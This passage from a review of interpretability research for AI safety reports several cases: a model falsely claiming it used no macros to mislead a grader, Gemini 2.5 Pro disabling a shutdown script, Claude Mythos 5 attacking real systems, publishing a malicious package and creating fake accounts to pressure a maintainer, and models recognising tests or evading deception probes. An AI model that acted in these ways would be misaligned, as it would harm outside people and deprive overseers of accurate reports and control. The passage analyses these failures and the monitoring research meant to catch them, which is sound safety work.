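In another case, the auditors used SAE features to check an explanation suggested by NLA descriptions. They gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. To test this, the auditors traced how SAE features contributed to the reply. Features for "ends with 91" were already active on the original problem,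 and they outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the calculator's output. The NLA descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The auditors took this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

A third case is more worrying and harder to confirm. During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script saying that it had not. Its written reasoning did not mention a grader, but the NLA descriptions did, and they described the line as a way to mislead the grader. The false line is suspicious on its own. The NLA descriptions add a plausible motive, but there is no independent record of the motive to check them against.

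In all three cases, investigators noticed a behaviour and then used internal tools to explain it. OpenAI did the same when it traced malicious answers to a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. These cases are good evidence that the tools help people form hypotheses. Even if a tool is often wrong, a hypothesis it suggests can be useful as long as another method can test it. But these cases can't be used to estimate how many faults the tools miss, because they include only faults that someone had already noticed.

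### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in use. Developers can check its written reasoning for signs that it recognises the test, but a model may represent this internally without writing it down.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such cases in Opus 4.6. They generated NLA descriptions for 50 random tokens of the model's response in each transcript, and counted the transcript as test-aware if any description referred to an evaluation. By this measure, the model showed awareness in 16% of tests of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, though it never mentioned a test in those transcripts. Anthropic reports figures of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. The measure exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and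 in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

Nobody knows the true rates, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the right direction. When they made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on every one. It also rose when they steered the model towards representing a test, and fell when they steered it away. They steered with difference vectors between a prompt announcing a test and a matched prompt that didn't, so they needed no SAE.

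The NLA measure can still miss suspicion that the model states openly. In an evaluation that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test more often than the measure detected this suspicion. The measure samples only fifty tokens from a response thousands of tokens long, and even the descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion did not mention it. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't give the share of transcripts in which the model recognised a test.

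To learn whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have to suppress that awareness and run the test again. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which takes many of its examples from Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes such an experiment. During safety tests, the Jacobian lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". Removing the representations behind those words could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. A model may therefore pass such a test partly because it recognises that it is being tested.

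Suppressing test-related representations is a more promising use of intervention than most of those in the earlier trials, because it only has to expose behaviour that a developer should know about, not produce a model that anyone would want to use. But an intervention can bring out bad behaviour simply by damaging the model, so researchers also need to try removing unrelated representations of similar strength. If only removing the test-related ones brings out bad behaviour, recognition of the test probably explains the model's restraint.

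The audit of Opus 4.6 used the same idea with the difference vectors. The researchers subtracted these vectors at every layer on nine safety evaluations, scaling them to at most a tenth of an activation's typical length. In six evaluations, neither the model's writing nor the NLA measure showed much awareness even before steering. In the other three, awareness declined steadily on both measures as the steering became stronger. This confirms that the steering suppressed awareness as intended, which researchers have to establish before they interpret any change in behaviour.

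### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises, and it later found a fourth. The instructions for each exercise ruled out internet access, but a faulty set-up had left it open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real.

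Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines whether the model's internals matched those statements. Most of the paper's evidence is behavioural. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown each piece of evidence from the run separately judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to write that it might be, but did not significantly change its actions. An unambiguous statement that it was on the live internet did stop it from uploading the package by the original route.

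The researchers also used NLAs and the template lens, or T-lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. Where the model called the environment simulated in its reasoning, the T-lens detected words of doubt such as "probably" and "perhaps" on 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly referred to a simulation, the NLA descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text did not raise the question.

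Anthropic says this evidence is inconclusive by itself and only weakly suggests unspoken doubt, which seems right. The difference on the T-lens is small. NLA descriptions include invented details, and one such as "a real Stripe checkout page" might mean only that the page had loaded properly.

In a second analysis, the researchers looked for signs that the models were rationalising. They asked Mythos 5 whether its actions could harm anyone, and examined 2,430 answers in which it called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of these answers (4%), the NLA descriptions repeatedly included phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that such phrases may just describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated.

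In the same analysis of an unreleased research model, the model said in 225 answers to one question that it would not proceed against a real target, but in 210 of these it then carried on with its task. The signal appeared in 10 of the 210. The researchers found no reliable signal in a comparison group of answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. If that comparison group was only the 15 remaining answers to this question, it was too small to be informative, because at the rate in the larger group, 15 answers would produce less than one signal on average.

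The interpretability results supported the same conclusion as the behavioural experiments, that the model's reasoning was biased, but that conclusion would hold without them. Anthropic's researchers trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more, mainly because they have less experience in judging interpretability results.

In a separate incident that July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during one of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) own security tests, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 runs included unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the incident for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*,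 replaying it in simulations and questioning the model. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, and that it gave invalid justifications for treating the targets as simulated. These behavioural methods were enough to expose the same kind of biased reasoning.

The incidents also revealed a failure of Anthropic's pre-release audit, which gave no warning of misalignment this severe in Mythos 5. Anthropic says this was because it had never tested a security exercise with mixed signs of reality and simulation and no solution within the permitted scope. A better tool for reading activations wouldn't have fixed that, because auditors can only read the activations a model produces in situations somebody has thought to try. Behavioural testing has the same weakness, which interpretability was supposed to avoid.

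### Monitors and repairs

Internal monitors could still have an advantage once a model is in use. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents and found that a new one, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A detector that reads activations doesn't have to rely on the model's written reasoning, although the probe results from training experiments show that it can fail in other ways.

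NLAs need too much compute for this work. They generate about 500 tokens for every activation, so reading every token becomes impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens, and the runs in the four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Linear probes and SAEs need only simple arithmetic on each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that they might work at the scale where NLAs can't. Probes have a better record than SAEs at detecting harmful requests. An auditor could use an NLA to work out what a model represents in a few suspicious passages, then train a probe to detect it everywhere else.

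More conventional protections would have stopped the incidents. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour when the company replayed it, and the security classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. The company had switched off its usual safeguards for the exercises. Its other remedies include isolating test environments from the internet and removing training tasks that reward bad behaviour. In these investigations, researchers used steering to test explanations and turned to training and outside safeguards to fix the problems.

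## What laboratories and researchers have concluded

By December 2026, two of the best-known interpretability teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had moved away from trying to explain whole models part by part. Their judgement counts as evidence because they have run experiments they never published and worked with models that outsiders can't inspect. But a company's team also chooses work that suits the company, and the field is small enough for its leading figures to influence one another. For example, Neel Nanda of DeepMind and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic both commented on drafts of an essay defending the goal of explaining whole models.

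### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority in March 2025, after SAE probes did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful prompts. On 1 December 2025, it announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely, and would instead work on whichever problems mattered most for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities.

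The team measures its progress with proxy tasks. A project starts from a goal, which the team calls a North Star, such as detecting deception in future AI systems. Researchers can't test a method on systems that don't exist yet, so they choose a task on current models, such as catching a model that lies about having faked a test. The task is a good proxy if success on it would convince them they were closer to the goal.

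Their main argument comes from their own work on SAEs. In 2024 they judged SAEs mostly by how well a few active features could rebuild an activation. Reconstruction error fell, but they couldn't say what that meant for anyone using the SAE. They learned far more from tasks, such as testing SAE probes on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

The team moved away from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because it judged that the benefits didn't justify the effort the field was spending on them, but it still calls them a powerful tool for discovery. In one project it supervised, researchers found features that seemed to fire depending on whether the model had learned facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features made the model give made-up answers to questions it would otherwise have declined, or decline to answer easy ones.

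A case from Anthropic also supported the preference for simple tools. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. When Lindsey's team subtracted a vector for recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs didn't improve on it.

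Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems, including when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. DeepMind's researchers investigated this without examining the model's activations. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

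These cases are good evidence for trying simple methods first, but weaker evidence that simple methods will remain sufficient. The Gemini investigation was easy because the model's output described the conflict behind its behaviour.

Nanda and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that anyone will soon reverse-engineer a leading model. SAE reconstruction error shows no sign of going away, and models compensate for ablated parts, which makes experiments harder to interpret. Models also now work through long chains of randomly sampled text and calls to outside tools, so explaining one token's computation explains only a small part of what they do. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, said Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. The team is more cautious in its post, where it calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several and accepts that it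 might work with enough time and investment.

### When a proxy stops tracking its goal

Any proxy becomes less reliable once people optimise for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a benchmark of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy could diverge from its goal, and to change the proxy when it does. This leaves open who should check, how often, and what would alert them if the scores still looked good.

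The Sonnet 4.5 case shows how hard this can be. Anthropic's alignment score was itself a proxy, and it had stopped tracking alignment. A drop to exactly 0% was suspicious enough to prompt an investigation, but a gradual fall to 3% might have been mistaken for progress.

The repair also needed a proxy. One obvious proxy, how often the model writes that it suspects a test, couldn't show which vector gave the truer picture. Lindsey's team found several vectors that eliminated such remarks without making the model blackmail anyone, and others that eliminated them and also led to blackmail. Choosing the vector that produced the most misbehaviour would have been worse, because the method would then have been selected to find a problem whether or not one existed.

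*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that proxy tasks displace work aimed at understanding. Work on a model's internals takes more resources than work on its prompts and outputs, but both are judged by the same scores, so projects survive by scoring well, whether or not they explain anything. The post says natural language autoencoders fail both as explanations and in practice, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description and the description may be invented. The criticism of them as explanations is fair, but the claim that they fail in practice is overstated, because their descriptions led Anthropic's auditors to the faulty training examples behind Claude's replies in Russian.

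One commenter on the DeepMind post thought the damage would come earlier, when researchers choose what to study. Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and a rule that work must produce useful results within ten years might have discouraged them. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that many people think such improvements can substantially reduce the risks from AI. The historical examples are all successes, so they can't show how often open-ended research proves useful.

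DeepMind's team allows curiosity-driven projects, but its researchers aim to know within two weeks whether one is promising. They then look for a task that would confirm the idea. Lindsey described a looser approach at Anthropic, where objective tasks are useful mainly as a final check. One of his projects began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. After a month or two, the team found a direction in activation space that seemed to represent the character, and only then asked whether keeping the activation along that direction high would make a model harder to jailbreak. Nanda and colleagues attribute such successes to good judgement and early access to new models, and expect most researchers to lack these advantages.

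### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which published the catalogue of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, had committed more to full decomposition than any other team. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The two main applications are detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also studies how models think and generalise, at more than one level of detail.

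His first reason is that written reasoning may be revealing less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, an investigation like DeepMind's study of Gemini could fail because the decisive thought never appears in the text. Monitors that read activations would then matter more, though someone would still have to show that they catch what text monitors miss.

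Lindsey's second reason is the growing number of incidents in which models have attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey also writes that Anthropic needs interpretability to anticipate how its training will shape models' alignment. Developers would benefit from knowing what a model will learn before they rely on it.

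These reasons are strong evidence about what Anthropic needs now, but weaker evidence about whether full decomposition can work. A company with incidents to explain might move its researchers even if the older programme were going well. The move also brings Anthropic close to DeepMind's position, though Nanda's team stressed what SAEs had failed to deliver, while Lindsey stresses problems that have become urgent.

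Anthropic still supports research on SAEs, and in June 2026 its fellowship programme published work by Der, Kamath and Thompson on turn-averaged SAEs. But some of its newer tools don't need a dictionary of features. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved Jacobian lens. The original averages over positions in text, some of which are noisy enough to spoil the average. The new version, called the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate average for each, and learns how much weight to give each cluster. In practice, it mostly discards the bad clusters. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. It is still a single matrix for each layer, so researchers can substitute it directly for the original.

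### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's SAE study of GPT-4, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao presents the essay as his own opinion, not OpenAI's.

He compares partial methods to debugging a program with print statements, which each give a little information but can add up to a misleading picture. A debugger shows the program's whole state, and often reveals at once that the programmer's assumptions were false. Fully understanding a model would help in the same way when its behaviour has several possible explanations, for example when it may be scheming against its developers.

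Gao's second argument is about future models, which may differ greatly from current ones. A developer who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will fail than one who knows only that it has worked so far.

Gao also disputes that this research lacks clear measures of progress. One test replaces a feature's real activations with values predicted from its written explanation, then checks whether the model still performs well. Another, causal scrubbing, swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. If the output changes, the explanation has left something out. On the strictest measures that Gao and others can devise, every existing method scores exactly zero. Gao takes this to mean that the field has plenty of room to measure improvement, but it also means that nobody has yet produced the kind of explanation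 he is asking for.

A sceptic replied to Gao that full understanding is probably unattainable, because an AI system contains more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to one question would not be enough, since the person would still have to rule out some hidden structure elsewhere that makes the answer wrong. The sceptic saw little reason to call the aim ambitious if it is only to get a more robust answer than current methods give, but still wanted most of this research to continue, partly because it is more likely to apply to future systems.

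Another commenter gave what may be a better reason for ambition. Pragmatic methods mostly find a signal of bad behaviour and then select against it, which encourages models to hide the signal. A deeper explanation might resist this longer, and would help developers correct the cause. Models have learned to evade deception probes in experiments, which supports the concern about hiding. The hoped-for benefits of a deeper explanation remain untested, because no one has a deep enough explanation of a large model.

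### Sparse weights and split weights

Some researchers hope to reach full understanding by training models that are easier to explain. Each neuron in an ordinary transformer takes input from every number in the residual stream. Training a weight-sparse transformer forces most weights to zero, so each part connects to only a few others and researchers can trace the remaining connections. Gao's team found circuits of about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, which are the individual numbers an attention head works with. The well-known 2022 circuit for choosing between two names in a sentence, a task of roughly similar complexity, used over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels. The new circuits also passed a somewhat stricter test. The researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over all the training text, whereas an average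 over examples of the task alone could still supply information about the task.

This comparison favours the new method, because the team built its models to be readable while the 2022 circuit came from an ordinary model. Randomly chosen neurons outside the selected circuits are also much harder to interpret. Gao accepts that the approach can't scale to the largest models. He hopes first for a fully readable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Recurring patterns in that readable model might help researchers understand larger ones. Researchers might also link a sparse model to an existing model on one narrow kind of text.

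A different bet is parameter decomposition, which splits up an existing network's weights instead of its activations. Stochastic parameter decomposition, one of the methods Gao calls promising, writes each weight matrix as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Component i measures how far the activation h points along v_i and writes the result along u_i, so it contributes (v_i·h)u_i. The components are trained to add up to the original weights, with only a few mattering on any given input. Suppose W doubles the first number in h and triples the second. One component can do the doubling and another the tripling. If the second number is zero, removing the tripling component doesn't change the output.

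Components are attractive for control because each specifies both what it reads and what it writes, whereas an SAE feature's label usually describes only what activates the feature. But later layers still process a component's output, so researchers still need to test its final effect on behaviour. The method first succeeded on toy networks whose mechanisms researchers already knew, which is a much easier test than a large language model.

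Others think existing networks are more readable than this work assumes. Cammarata claims that most neurons have one main job. If so, researchers could study those neurons directly. His employer, Goodfire, argues in *On optimism for interpretability* that people can build leading AI systems they understand, and that the question is whether they can do it before superintelligent models are widely used. Goodfire has a commercial interest in that view, so its published experiments deserve more weight than its optimism.

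### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

DeepMind's team would judge ambitious research by its results on tasks, as it would any other research. Suppose a researcher claims to have found how a model represents being tested, and the evidence is an SAE feature that has causal effects and whose top-activating texts seem to be about tests. Nanda and colleagues consider this weak evidence. They would be more convinced if steering with a vector built from prompts about testing made the model blackmail someone more often, because that result doesn't depend on trusting a feature's label.

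In practice, their advice amounts to a few checks:

- The researcher can name the safety problem that the work is meant to help with.
- The explanation predicts something that could turn out to be false, such as the effect of changing one line of a prompt.
- Someone has already tried prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probes and simple steering on the same problem.
- The result holds on a different kind of input from the one used to develop it.

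Tasks that test understanding of a model needn't be narrow or require a complete account of it. In one project, researchers suspected that training a model to reason mostly teaches it when to use behaviours it already has, such as stopping to reconsider. To test this, they had the original model write the answers and used the trained model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance.

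The two camps disagree most directly on this point. Gao wants the field to reward explanations that pass stricter tests, even if they are no more immediately useful than earlier ones. That could lead researchers to spend ten years on explanations that nobody ever manages to use. DeepMind's standard has a different drawback, because a method that needs ten years to beat a simple probe would look like a failure for most of that time.

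### Handing the work to AI agents

The labour involved matters less if AI systems can do it. Nanda and colleagues list investigations by agents among the field's recent successes, and Cammarata wants agents to test far more explanations of neurons than people could. One of the commenters who defended Gao's programme also counted on automation to finish it in time.

*Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, discusses a different kind of user, such as a family doctor who uses AI to help with a diagnosis and can't be expected to search a dictionary of features. The agenda notes that not all SAE features are interpretable or useful for intervening on a model, and considers letting people question and edit models in ordinary language instead. It warns that a model's explanations of itself are unreliable, so the answers would need checking against the model's mechanisms. A fluent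 but wrong description of the internals could leave the doctor worse off than having no assistant.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a third position that tries to combine the two camps. It shares the pragmatists' view that research needs grounding in a model's behaviour and data, but argues that both camps miss something. It introduces predictive concept decoders, an approach that trains an AI system to interpret the model instead of having people assemble an explanation from small parts.

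Automated agents still need good tools. In AuditBench, giving an agent SAE features often failed to help it find a planted fault, even when the features were relevant. Automation may also strengthen methods that don't use a model's internals. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure, and found fixes for all ten without reducing the models' abilities. The benchmarks are proxies too, so this doesn't prove that the underlying problems are gone. But if agents can find such fixes easily, training becomes a stronger alternative to steering with features.

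### Common ground and what would change minds

The camps' slogans exaggerate their differences. Sharkey and colleagues, who include researchers from Anthropic, DeepMind and several independent groups, list the lack of solid theory behind current decomposition methods among the field's problems in their joint review. Nanda's team thinks ambitious work should continue, and Gao concedes that full understanding might be impossible. Both sides want evidence from experiments that can fail. They mainly disagree about how long to wait for a method that can't yet compete, and whether there is time.

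DeepMind's team has said it would be won over by a complex method that verifiably works on an important task after simpler ones have failed. A circuit or weight decomposition would meet that standard if it let auditors find a large model's hidden goal after probes and ordinary questioning had missed it.

Gao's case would weaken if sparse circuits kept failing the stricter tests, or if researchers could never use them to explain anything except small models built to be readable. A readable GPT-1 would strengthen it, especially if what researchers learned from it helped them explain the next model faster.

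The most informative test of Anthropic's new priorities would use incidents that played no part in developing its monitors. The priorities would look right if monitors that read activations caught incidents of misbehaviour that text monitors missed, without raising many false alarms. If the activation monitors missed them too, Anthropic would have less reason to expect that a model's internals can make up for written reasoning that reveals less.
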